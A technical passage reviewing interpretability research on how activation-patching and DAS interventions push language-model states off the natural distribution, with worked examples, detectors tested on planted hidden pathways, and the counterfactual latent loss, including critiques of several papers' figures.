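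Grant and colleagues prove a general version. Take any non-empty set M of states with d coordinates, and let Iᵢ be the set of values that coordinate i takes somewhere in M. Call M patch-closed if copying any selection of coordinates from one member to another always gives a member of M. Then

M is patch-closed if and only if M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d.

M is patch-closed exactly when it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. If M contains every combination, copying a coordinate from one state in M into another always gives a state in M. Conversely, suppose M is patch-closed, and let (t₁, …, t_d) be any combination of values that occur. For each i, some state h⁽ⁱ⁾ in M has the value tᵢ at coordinate i. We start with h⁽¹⁾ and copy in the second coordinate of h⁽²⁾, the third of h⁽³⁾, and so on. Each step gives a state in M, and the final state is (t₁, …, t_d).

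If M is also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then each Iᵢ is an interval and M is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Non-convex sets can also be patch-closed, such as the set of four points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), although the paper's main text describes such boxes as the only exception.

Geiger and colleagues' small network takes those same four points as inputs. Its hidden states are the four points rotated, and the rotated set is not patch-closed, so swaps worked reliably only after undoing the rotation. The theorem also applies to the blocks that DAS swaps. If some combination of two blocks' values never occurs in the natural states, perhaps because the two variables are correlated in the data, some swap will produce it.

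The theorem doesn't limit how far the new states lie from the natural ones. Suppose natural states are spread evenly over the surface of a ball in 4,096 dimensions, and we swap half the coordinates of two random states. About half of the results lie outside the ball, but the swap typically changes a state's distance from the centre by less than 1%. Real activations probably occupy a thinner and more curved region than this, so we have to measure the size of the problem.

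### Measuring the distance

Grant and colleagues measured three interventions:

| Intervention | Model and layer | Edited states | What each edited state was meant to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the difference between two class means | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers | 100 contexts, four token positions, at each layer | A real state with the intended entity or attribute in that position |
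| SAE reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 | The original activation |
| Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap | A 7B Llama-based model, at the layer used in the original Boundless DAS study | 1,000 | A real state with the intended variable values |

Their main measure is the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). It treats two samples of states as two piles of earth, each with a total weight of 1, and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. Suppose a natural sample contains two states, at 0 and 10 on a line. An edited sample at 1 and 11 has an EMD of 1, and an edited sample with both states at 5 has an EMD of 5, even though its average matches the natural one. If an edit swaps the two states, the EMD is zero because the samples are identical. EMD therefore measures how natural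 the edited states look as a group, but not whether each one has its intended meaning.

Two samples of natural states also differ somewhat, especially in thousands of dimensions. As a baseline, Grant and colleagues calculated the EMD between a natural sample and the real states that the edits were meant to match. The EMD for the edited states exceeded this baseline for all three interventions. They conclude only that divergence is common, not that the methods or published findings based on them are wrong.

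The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its direction. The paper's formula for EMD uses ordinary distance, but the calculation used the GeomLoss package with a setting that probably replaces it with half the squared distance. A comment in PythonOT's *Source code for ot.bregman._geomloss* mentions this halving. In that case, the sample at 1 and 11 would score 0.5 and the sample at 5 would score 12.5, so a fivefold difference in distance becomes a 25-fold difference in the score. Grant and colleagues also note that EMD did not necessarily track how different the plotted states looked, although they chose layer 10 for the mean-difference plot because it had the lowest EMD.

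They therefore calculated several other measures as well, which respond to different kinds of departure:

| Measure | What it calculates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Distance or angle to the closest natural state | Many edited states crowding around a few natural ones |
| One-to-one pairing | The cheapest matching in which each natural state has only one partner | Which edited states have the wrong meaning, as with EMD |
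| Local PCA distance | Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states | Movement along that surface, past the point where natural states end |
| Local linear reconstruction | Error when rebuilding the state as a weighted sum of its neighbours | States beyond the neighbours, because the weights must sum to 1 but can be negative |
| Kernel density | How densely natural states fill the surrounding area | Fine structure, if the chosen smoothing width is too large |

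For example, if the natural states lie on a line between (0, 0) and (10, 0), an edited state at (30, 0) is 20 away from its nearest neighbour but has a local PCA distance of zero. This matters for steering, which often pushes a state far along a direction of natural variation.

Another approach is to compare two edits that move the state equally far. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, patching and added noise in Gemma 3. It measured how much each edit changed an activation's direction and length, and compared this with the natural variation over 3,000 trials. The changes were similar at two neighbouring token positions, but only edits at the first position markedly changed the confidence the model expressed. This is good evidence against general disruption, which should have had an effect at both positions. It is weaker evidence against a hidden pathway,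 which could exist at only one of them.

### Divergence that does not matter

A large distance can be harmless if the later computation ignores it, which is true of any change in the behavioural null-space. For a later computation ψ and a set X of states, Grant and colleagues define this as

N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }.

A divergence that leaves ψ's output unchanged doesn't threaten a claim about what ψ computes as a whole, but it may still threaten a claim about the steps within ψ. The slides for Grant and colleagues use a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) and the change v = (1, 1). The matrix turns v into (0, 0) because the products in each row cancel (1 − 1 and 2 − 2), but every individual product still changes. Similarly, a change at layer 10 could alter layer 15 and cancel out before the output.

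Harmless divergence can also come from correlated variables. Suppose natural states run along a line from (1, 0.5) to (5, 2.5), and the later layers use only the sign of the second number. Copying the second number of (1, 0.5) into (5, 2.5) gives (5, 0.5). No input produces that pair, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same. This change isn't in the behavioural null-space, because subtracting the same 2 from the second number of (1, 0.5) would give (1, −1.5) and change the sign. Grant and colleagues accept that harmless divergences exist outside the null-space, but they think no complete list is possible because what counts as harmless depends on the claim being made.

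Their slides distinguish between claiming to have found *a* pathway that does X and claiming to have found *the* pathway that does X. An edit that works through a route natural inputs never use can support only the first claim.

### A unit that only edited states activate

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or leaves behind a change that shows up only in another context. They illustrate the first with a network that reads a state (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) into three units:

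- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. The network outputs class A if the score is positive and class B if it is zero. Each class has two natural states, labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2 in the table below. The mean state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the mean-difference vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to B1 or B2 should make the network output A.

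| State | Values | Units 1, 2, 3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |

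Both patches succeed. For patched B1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero on every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss this and conclude that the network represents the class by the mean difference. Patched B2 is also an unnatural state, but it produces the same unit values as A1. The paper states that the patch works only by activating an unnatural circuit, which is true of B1 but not of B2.

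To confirm that divergence caused the effect, Grant and colleagues project the edited states onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural states. Here the hull is the line segment between A1 and A2. Both patched states project onto its midpoint, unit 3 becomes inactive, and the answer returns to B.

However, the midpoint is the mean of class A, and the last row of the table shows that the network doesn't classify this mean as A. On the line of states (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), unit 1 is positive when t is above 0.5 and unit 2 is positive when t is below 0.5, so both are zero only at the midpoint. The projection therefore moves each patched state to the one point on the line that doesn't behave like class A, and the effect would disappear there whatever caused it. It also disappears for patched B2, which never used unit 3. A point inside the convex hull may not be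 a natural state or behave like the class whose states surround it.

A hidden pathway can also exist without a silent unit. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is the sign of h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ in natural states, so the two cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) has an output of 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) has an output of −1. Copying only h₂ from the source into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, matching the source. Each coordinate still has a value it takes naturally, but h₁ and h₂ no longer cancel as they do in every natural state. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in practical models.

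### A change that appears in another context

A patch can look correct in every test and still have altered the network's behaviour somewhere else. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the three-unit network with a number q, which represents the context, and a third possible answer, C. The scores are now

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + q − 1

The network outputs the letter with the highest score, or the earlier letter if there is a tie. Patched B1 has a value of 0.5 at unit 3 and zero elsewhere, so its scores for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and q − 0.5. The network therefore outputs A, as intended, if q is at most 0.75, and C if q is higher.

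The paper puts the natural limit at 1, below which q would not cause an answer of C. With the stated weights, the natural switch comes later. Unit 3 is zero for every natural state, so C scores q − 1. That score is 0 at q = 1, and it must exceed 0.25 for C to win. B1, B2 and A1 therefore switch at q = 1.25, and A2 switches at 1.5. The patch causes a wrong answer for q between 0.75 and 1.25, a range twice as wide as the paper describes. Patched B2, which has the same unit values as A1, switches at the natural point.

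Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, meaning one that lies in the behavioural null-space for some contexts but not all. Because nobody can test every context, they recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and repeat their interventions in varied contexts. They also suggest checking whether an edit activates ReLU units that are inactive in natural states. In this example, that check would have found unit 3 without a test at q = 0.8.

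### An algorithm for classifying a divergence

For researchers who are willing to treat the null-space as the full set of harmless changes, Grant and colleagues propose a procedure they call Algorithm 1:

1. Take an edited state that is meant to belong to class K and find its nearest neighbours among the natural states of that class.
2. Fit a flat surface through those neighbours with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which they vary most.
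3. Project the edited state onto the surface. The divergence v is the edited state minus its projection.
4. Add v to each state in an evaluation set and measure how much the output of ψ changes.
5. If the largest change is within a chosen tolerance, label v harmless. Otherwise, label it harmful.

We can run this by hand on the three-unit network, using A1 and A2 as the neighbours and the four natural states as the evaluation set. Both patched states project onto the midpoint, so the divergence in h₄ is −0.5 for patched B1 and +0.5 for patched B2.

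| Edited state | Divergence | Largest change in the score | Does any answer change? | Unit behind the patched answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched B1 | (0, 0, 0, −0.5) | 0.5 | No | Unit 3, silent on natural states |
| Patched B2 | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 | Yes, B2 becomes A | Unit 1, active on A1 |

If ψ is the score and the tolerance is small, the algorithm labels both divergences harmful. If ψ is the answer, it mislabels both, marking the edit that used the hidden unit as harmless and the one that used an ordinary unit as harmful. The labels also depend on the evaluation set. If it contains only B1 and B2, the divergence of patched B1 doesn't change even the score, so the algorithm would label it harmless with either choice of ψ.

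These errors can occur because the algorithm tests v on other states, where it may have a different effect than it had in the experiment. This also causes a false alarm in the example where only a sign matters. The edited state (5, 0.5) projects to (4.2, 2.1), so v = (0.8, −1.6). Adding v to (1, 0.5) makes the second number negative, even though the edited state itself gives the right output. Grant and colleagues describe the procedure as an approximation that isn't guaranteed to work, particularly for changes that appear only in some contexts. They consider how to identify harmful divergence reliably an open problem.

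### A distance threshold in the reward-lens library

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, turned the distinction into an automatic warning. The library analyses reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It swaps the output of one attention or MLP layer between a preferred and a dispreferred answer, then measures how the reward changes. The check first estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's natural activations. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation a,

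D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)],

which measures distance relative to the natural spread in each direction. By default, the library flags an activation if D is above 2. It labels a flagged activation harmless if the patch changes the reward by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise. A reliability score gives the share of components without a pernicious label, and the library warns the user if this is below 0.7.

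A threshold of 2 is familiar from one-dimensional statistics, where about 5% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. But D combines the deviations in all d dimensions. The average of D² over the natural distribution is exactly d, whatever its shape, provided that Σ is the true covariance and has an inverse. For Gaussian data, almost all values of D are close to √d. The share of perfectly natural Gaussian states above the threshold grows quickly:

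| Dimensions | Typical D (√d) | Natural states with D above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 64 | Practically all |

The two reward models that Nadaf tested have activations with 4,096 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a threshold that flagged 5% of natural Gaussian states would be about 65. A threshold of 2 would flag essentially every state, so the label would depend only on the size of the effect. In one helpfulness example, the three largest patching effects were 30.3, 11.5 and 6.1 reward units. For a pair of answers with the average reward difference of 6.4, all three components would count as pernicious because they affect the reward most, whether or not their activations were unusual.

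An estimate of Σ from 4,096 or fewer activations has no inverse, so the software may behave differently. A common fix adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ, which lowers the distances by an amount that depends on the constant. The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using D for natural activations that were not used to estimate Σ. Even with that threshold, the check would often detect nothing wrong, because the copied output came from a real run.

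### Testing the detectors on known hidden pathways

Testing whether any of these measures can identify harm requires cases where the true mechanism is known. Liu and Chen created such cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the models chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

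Each planted unit computes ReLU(u · x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP at the final position and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than any value of u · x on the benchmark prompts, so the unit outputs zero on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that raises u · x above b activates the unit. Liu and Chen then repeat the intervention with the planted units switched off. If the intervention produced the intended answer the first time, but the answer now changes back to the original, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

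Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of scores over the four models and two tasks. Some pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, while others kept every neuron within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

| Detector | Individual units leave their range | Only the combination is unusual |
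|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances were often worse than guessing at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while a genuine success often takes a larger edit. Distance did better when they included failed interventions, with local PCA scoring 0.65 to 0.84 for pathways visible in individual units. But researchers draw conclusions mainly from the edits that succeed.

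Algorithm 1 did better than distance on most visible pathways, probably because it also measures an effect on the output. In a separate synthetic network, with the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, the three distance measures wrongly flagged 93 to 100% of harmless null-space divergences, while Algorithm 1 wrongly flagged 4%. Algorithm 1 was still unreliable on language models when only the combination was unusual.

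The clamping test is Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It records the range of each later MLP neuron over natural runs that give the same answer as the edited run. It then repeats the edited run with every neuron clamped to its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. A null-space divergence scores zero if it leaves the later neurons unchanged. The good results in the middle column follow partly from the test's design, because forcing a silent planted unit back to zero is almost the same as switching it off. For unusual combinations, it helped to project the later activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural ones before clamping them. This worked in the Pythia models and on one of the two Qwen tasks, but results on the other Qwen task stayed at chance.

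Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the four models without planted pathways. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, clamping removed more than the model's typical margin between the two answers in at most 0.8% of successful edits on any task. How far an edit moved the state was only weakly correlated with its HPC score, with average rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.21.

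These results are reassuring about pathways that push individual MLP neurons out of their natural range at the final position. The same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through planted pathways of that kind, but at most 2.6% of those through unusual combinations. The test also doesn't cover attention or other token positions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the test did find suspicious cases when Liu and Chen trained DAS with both the direction it would normally find and the main direction of natural variation excluded. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of the 154 successes depended on neurons outside their natural range. These neurons were not dormant on natural inputs. Without a planted pathway to switch off, Liu and Chen can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong, and clamping may overstate the dependence if later layers compensate for it.

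## A loss that pulls patched states toward natural ones

Detectors such as HPC examine an intervention after training. Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent divergence during training. Their counterfactual latent (CL) loss compares the edited state with natural states that have the intended variable values. This rewards the map for keeping edited states natural, which ordinary DAS doesn't do. The loss affects only how the map learns, and the model under study stays frozen.

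### A substitute for a network that nobody can edit

Satchel Grant, the first author of that work, had devised the loss for a different problem. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) tests whether two networks store the same information in interchangeable form. Model alignment search (MAS) learns a rotation for each network that separates the part of the state that matters for behaviour from the rest. It then copies that part from one network into the other and checks whether the receiving network behaves as predicted. It does this in both directions, and also between two runs of the same network. The final score is the lowest IIA of any direction.

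Most of the experiments used small networks that read up to 20 object tokens and must then produce the same number of response tokens. In recurrent networks, which update a single state vector as they read, four dimensions were enough to transfer this behaviour. Networks trained to output the count modulo 4, or rounded to a multiple of 3, represented numbers differently from networks that simply count.

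An older method, model stitching, replaces the receiving network's whole state with a transformed copy of the other network's state. It worked almost perfectly even when the transformation could use only two dimensions. Grant doesn't treat this as evidence for the method, because a stitched state only has to trigger the right output. The transformation can therefore learn one adequate state for each behaviour and ignore how the receiving network's states naturally vary.

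The CL loss comes from a variant of MAS for comparing artificial networks with brains. Neuroscientists can often record a brain's activity but can't edit it, so they have no output from an edited brain to train on. Grant simulated this with two artificial networks, one of which could not be edited during training. In place of the missing output, Grant searched the recorded states for one with the variable values that the edit should produce, called the CL vector, and trained the edited state to match it.

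With the CL loss, edits into the off-limits network worked better than with two kinds of stitching, and edits in the other direction worked as well as under full MAS. Grant could measure this because the off-limits network was an artificial one standing in for a brain. Grant also used this access to select results, reporting the training step with the best IIA in the off-limits direction and the best of three loss weights and three subspace sizes. Selecting by that score with a real brain would require stimulating it. Grant suggests training on recordings and saving the stimulation for a final test.

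### The formula, with numbers

DAS researchers can edit their model, so Grant and colleagues use the CL loss alongside the output loss. They average m natural states whose inputs all have the intended variable values:

h_CL = (1/m) Σᵢ h(xᵢ)

L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖)

L_total = L_DAS + ε L_CL

The first term of L_CL is half the squared distance between the edited state and the CL vector. The second term subtracts half the cosine similarity between them. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. L_CL is lowest, at −0.5, when the edited state equals the CL vector.

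Consider a simplified version of the landmark experiment in which a state has two numbers. The first is positive for the Louvre and negative for the Colosseum, and the second is positive for "the city of" and negative for "the country of". The base state is (−1, 1) and the source state is (1, −1), and the patch should produce a state for the Louvre and a city. If two real prompts of that kind give (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9), the CL vector is (1, 1). Here are two directions that DAS might learn:

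| Direction patched | Edited state | Half squared distance | Half cosine similarity | CL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (3, 1)/√10 | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the later layers use only the signs, both patches make the model answer "Paris" and have the same DAS loss. The CL loss is lower for the first, so in this case it penalises a harmless divergence, since (0.2, 1.4) has exactly the same effect on the output as (1, 1).

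Suppose the later layers give "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after the first patch and 0.95 after the second. The DAS losses are then 0.105 and 0.051, so training with DAS alone leads to the tilted direction. With the CL loss added, the first direction has the lower total loss once ε exceeds about 0.11. A larger ε favors a more natural state, even when its effect on the output is weaker.

### Comparing only the causal part

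Real states also contain information unrelated to the hypothesis. Suppose the example had a third number that varies at random, with an average of 0 over the natural states and a value of 5 in the base. A good patch would leave it at 5, but the CL loss would then include ½ · 5² = 12.5 for this number, far more than the 0.4 for the tilted direction.

Grant and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that covers only the causal subspaces. For each variable, in the map's coordinates, it keeps that variable's block of the edited state and of the CL vector, sets everything else to zero, and converts both back. It then applies the same formula to the two results and sums the losses over all variables. The gradient doesn't pass through the CL vector, so each training step treats it as a fixed target and adjusts the edited state.

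This version can fail without the output loss. If a fourth number equaled 3 in every natural state, a map that assigned it to the landmark variable would get the lowest possible loss for that variable, because the source and the CL vector would always agree on that number. But patching it would change nothing. The original version would penalize this map, since the unchanged state would still look like the Colosseum. Grant and colleagues used the restricted version alone only on artificial states, in which every number varies. In a language model, it would be safer to keep the DAS loss as well.

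### A test on a 7B language model

Grant and colleagues added the original CL loss to an existing Boundless DAS experiment on a 7B Llama-based model. The task, according to their slides, is price tagging, in which the model has to say whether a price falls within a given range. They used a public tutorial that reproduces the experiment and changed only ε. Prices vary continuously, so the dataset rarely contained an input with the exact values that an edit should produce. They therefore generated a matching text for each intervention, so each CL vector probably came from one natural state instead of an average.

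As ε increased from zero, the earth mover's distance (EMD) between edited and natural states fell. For small values of ε, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed the same or possibly improved slightly.

The fall in EMD is less informative than the fact that IIA held. In this experiment, the CL vectors are the same natural states that the edits should match, so the loss trains almost directly for what EMD measures. Because IIA held, ordinary DAS had evidently settled on a map that moved the states further than the task required, which its IIA would not have revealed. However, the test covers one task in one model, and the loss's only demonstrated benefit is lower divergence. Grant and colleagues didn't test whether the new map transferred better to other data or whether it changed which later units produced the answer.

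### Ten classes with known features

They looked for such a benefit in artificial data with known causal features. Each state has 18 numbers. The first is near −1 or 1 and the second is near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives ten combinations, one for each class. The other sixteen are random noise. The model under study is a small MLP trained to predict the class from these states.

Grant and colleagues trained one set of maps on the MLP's output and another on the restricted CL loss alone. They trained each map on eight of the ten classes and tested it on data that included the other two.

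| Loss used to train the map | EMD along the two features | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS (output only) | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| CL only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

The CL maps were trained without the MLP's answers, yet their patches produced the right answer at least as often as those of the output-trained maps. The IIA difference is only about 0.2 percentage points. The EMD difference is much larger, but some of it may come from how Grant and colleagues selected the maps. They picked the best output-trained map by its IIA and the best CL map by its EMD, which favours the DAS loss in the IIA column and the CL loss in the EMD column. Selecting both by the same score would give a fairer comparison.

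There is also an error in the printed description of the data. It gives the noise on each of the two features a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.2. The difference between the two noise terms would then have a variance of

0.01 + 0.01 − 2 · 0.2 = −0.38,

which is impossible. With these variances, the covariance can't exceed 0.01. Perhaps 0.2 was the correlation, which would make the covariance 0.002. The noise was probably small in any case, because classes can be as little as one unit apart and the IIA was above 0.99. But the strength of the correlation affects how far a swap moves a state from its class, so it matters to anyone trying to repeat the experiment. The public code should show which value they used.

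### Transfer to classes with different spacing

In a harder test, they split eight of the classes into a dense group of four and a sparse group of four. They trained a separate MLP and maps on each group, then applied each map to the other group. Maps trained with the CL loss had higher IIA on the new group than maps trained on the output.

The spacing between classes could explain this. Suppose the sparse classes are two units apart along a feature, with the boundary between neighbours one unit from each. A patch that misses its target by 0.7 still gives the right class, and the output loss barely penalises the error. If the dense classes are one unit apart, the boundary is only 0.5 away and the same error gives the wrong class. The CL loss penalises the error in both groups because it specifies where the state should land, not just on which side of the boundary.

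Grant and colleagues then used a regression to see whether divergence predicts poor transfer. It covered 30 trainings, made up of three losses (output, CL and both together), two groups of classes and five random seeds. The fitted line was

IIA on the held-out group = 0.9885 − 0.3424 × EMD in training.

Each 0.1 increase in EMD was therefore associated with a drop in IIA of about 3.4 percentage points. EMD explained 73% of the variation in IIA (R² = 0.73, p < 0.001).

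The correlation is strong, but it doesn't establish that divergence is the cause. The 30 trainings differ in their loss, which affects both quantities. If the CL loss lowers EMD and separately improves transfer by giving the map more precise targets, pooling the losses would produce a similar line even if EMD had no effect of its own. Fitting each loss separately would help tell these explanations apart. The p-value is also less certain than it looks. The regression diagnostics show that the errors are far from normally distributed, with a long tail of trainings that transferred much worse than the line predicts, and a few such cases can strongly influence a fit to 30 points.

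The transfer result still suggests preferring the map with the lower EMD when two maps have the same IIA on their training classes, at least in simple settings like this one. But better transfer is no evidence that a hidden pathway has become inactive, because an inaccurate patch can fail on new classes without using such a pathway.

### A small loss with the wrong mechanism

Grant and colleagues' three-unit network shows why the CL loss might leave a hidden pathway in place. Its natural class A states are A1 = (1, 0, 1, 0) and A2 = (0, 1, 1, 0), so the CL vector for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). We can apply the original CL loss to the natural states and to the two states that mean-difference patching produced:

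| State | CL loss | Network's answer | Unit behind an answer of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (natural) | −0.18 | A | Unit 1 |
| A2 (natural) | −0.18 | A | Unit 2 |
| Patched B1 | −0.34 | A | Unit 3, silent on natural states |
| Patched B2 | −0.34 | A | Unit 1 |
| The CL vector itself | −0.50 | B | None |

Patched B1 relies on the hidden unit and patched B2 on an ordinary one, but they have the same loss, which is lower than that of the real class A states. The average has the lowest loss, even though the network assigns it to the wrong class. Adding the DAS loss would keep the edited state away from the average, but it wouldn't favour the ordinary unit over the hidden one. It would probably favour the hidden unit, because patched B1 has the higher score for A.

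A network with two natural states per class is an extreme case, but averages cause the same trouble whenever natural states lie on a curve. For example, states spread evenly around a circle average to its centre, where none of them lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) distinguishes straight-line steering from steering along the curve for a similar reason.

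Replacing the average with single recorded states, as Grant did, doesn't solve this. If the circle has a radius of 1 and the target is a random point on it, half the squared distance to the target is 0.5 from the centre but averages 1 from a point on the circle. The distance term would therefore still pull the edited state to the centre, even though every target is natural. Pulling each edited state toward the nearest natural state with the intended values might work better, but it would complicate the search.

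The CL loss also assumes the researcher's hypothesis, because someone has to label natural states with values of the hypothesised variables before training. If the model in the landmark experiment doesn't store the landmark and the kind of answer separately, a CL vector for "Louvre and city" still exists, because real prompts of that kind exist. A low loss then means the map can assemble something close to that state from parts of the base and source states. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, since a wrong hypothesis may leave the loss high however long the map trains. But it is weaker than independent confirmation, because the labels and the expected outputs come from the same hypothesis.

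Grant and colleagues present the CL loss as a first step. They acknowledge that it reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and that they tested the restricted version only in a few simple cases. They also expect that many practical projects can manage with large and varied sets of test interventions. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, took a similar approach. It measured and reported the divergence of its edits instead of using training to reduce it, and applied the same edit at five depths and on three sets of prompts to check that the result did not depend on context. For edits that it treated as clearly off-manifold, it compared only the order of the effects, not their size.

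### A penalty on later layers

A loss meant to keep an intervention reliable can apply somewhere other than the edited site. It can set a gentler target for the output, for example. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe CDAS, which trains a patch to match the source run's full next-token probabilities instead of a single answer. Liu and Chen instead put a penalty between the edited site and the output, where a hidden pathway would have to act.

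They first showed that DAS will use a hidden pathway by training it on their four language models with planted pathways. When these pathways were visible in individual neurons, the planted units supplied more than half of the model's preference for the new answer in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task. On the "is" or "are" task, that share of successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low share to a strong natural signal on that task, which DAS could use instead of the planted pathway.

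In GPT-2 small, they then added a term to the DAS loss, with a weight of 5. The term measures how far the later MLP activations lie from the region where they fall in natural runs with the intended answer, relative to the activations' size. They also tried a restricted version of DAS that could not use the main directions of natural variation or the direction DAS finds in the unaltered model. The results below are for the pronoun task and the visible kinds of pathway.

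| Intervention | Success without penalty | Successes through planted units | Success with penalty | Successes through planted units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS | 94–98% | 98.5–100% | 87–89% | 4.5–4.7% |
| Restricted DAS | 34.5–66% | 100% | 17–41% | 92–100% |

For ordinary DAS, the penalty almost eliminated the use of planted units and lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. The model already had a natural pathway to the answer, and DAS used it once the penalty discouraged the easier pathway through the planted units. Restricted DAS had little access to the natural pathway. The penalty made it fail more often, but nearly all of its remaining successes still came from the planted units.

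This test favors the penalty because it is computed from the same later activations that the planted pathways disturb. On the same task, DAS without the penalty already did not use pathways that kept every neuron within its natural range, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would help against them. Liu and Chen also tested the penalty on only one small model.

Even so, this is direct evidence that changing the training objective can steer an intervention away from a hidden pathway. No experiment with the CL loss provides such evidence, and the CL loss might not work as well. In Liu and Chen's detector tests, successes through planted pathways were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were, so a loss based on distance at the edited site might not discourage the use of those pathways. Training a map with the CL loss on a model with planted pathways would show whether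 it does, at least for pathways of this kind.

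## Why learned directions can change the output more than the whole state

Training DAS on the output alone can produce divergent states. The loss also rewards a stronger effect, even when the effect is already stronger than anything the network produces at that site.

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction to patch. One of their 29 grammar tasks pairs "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", with "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They patched one direction of the residual stream from one sentence into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb form. Taking the best position in each layer and averaging over layers, they found that in Pythia-1b DAS scored 10.74, a linear probe 3.66 and a random direction 0.03.

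The benchmark also reports scores for whole-state patching, computed the same way. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided DAS's published scores by the whole-state scores and found that the median ratio was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes. Copying one direction therefore typically moved the output two to three times as far as copying the entire state. If the score measured what the network does at the site, one direction would be contributing more than the entire state that includes it.

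### Total effect, site effect and excess

Let z be the model's score for the source answer minus its score for the base answer, so that z rises as the model moves from "is" towards "are". Three changes in z matter here:

- T, the total effect, is the change when the source input replaces the whole base input.
- G, the site effect, is the change when whole-state patching copies the source state at one site.
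- e is the change when a patch copies only one direction at that site.

The excess is e − G, the effect of the learned direction minus the effect of copying the whole state. Suppose z is −3 on the base sentence and +3 on the source sentence, so T is 6. If copying the whole state at "authors" in some layer raises z from −3 to −1, then G is 2, or a third of T. If a learned direction there has an effect e of 5, the excess is 3.

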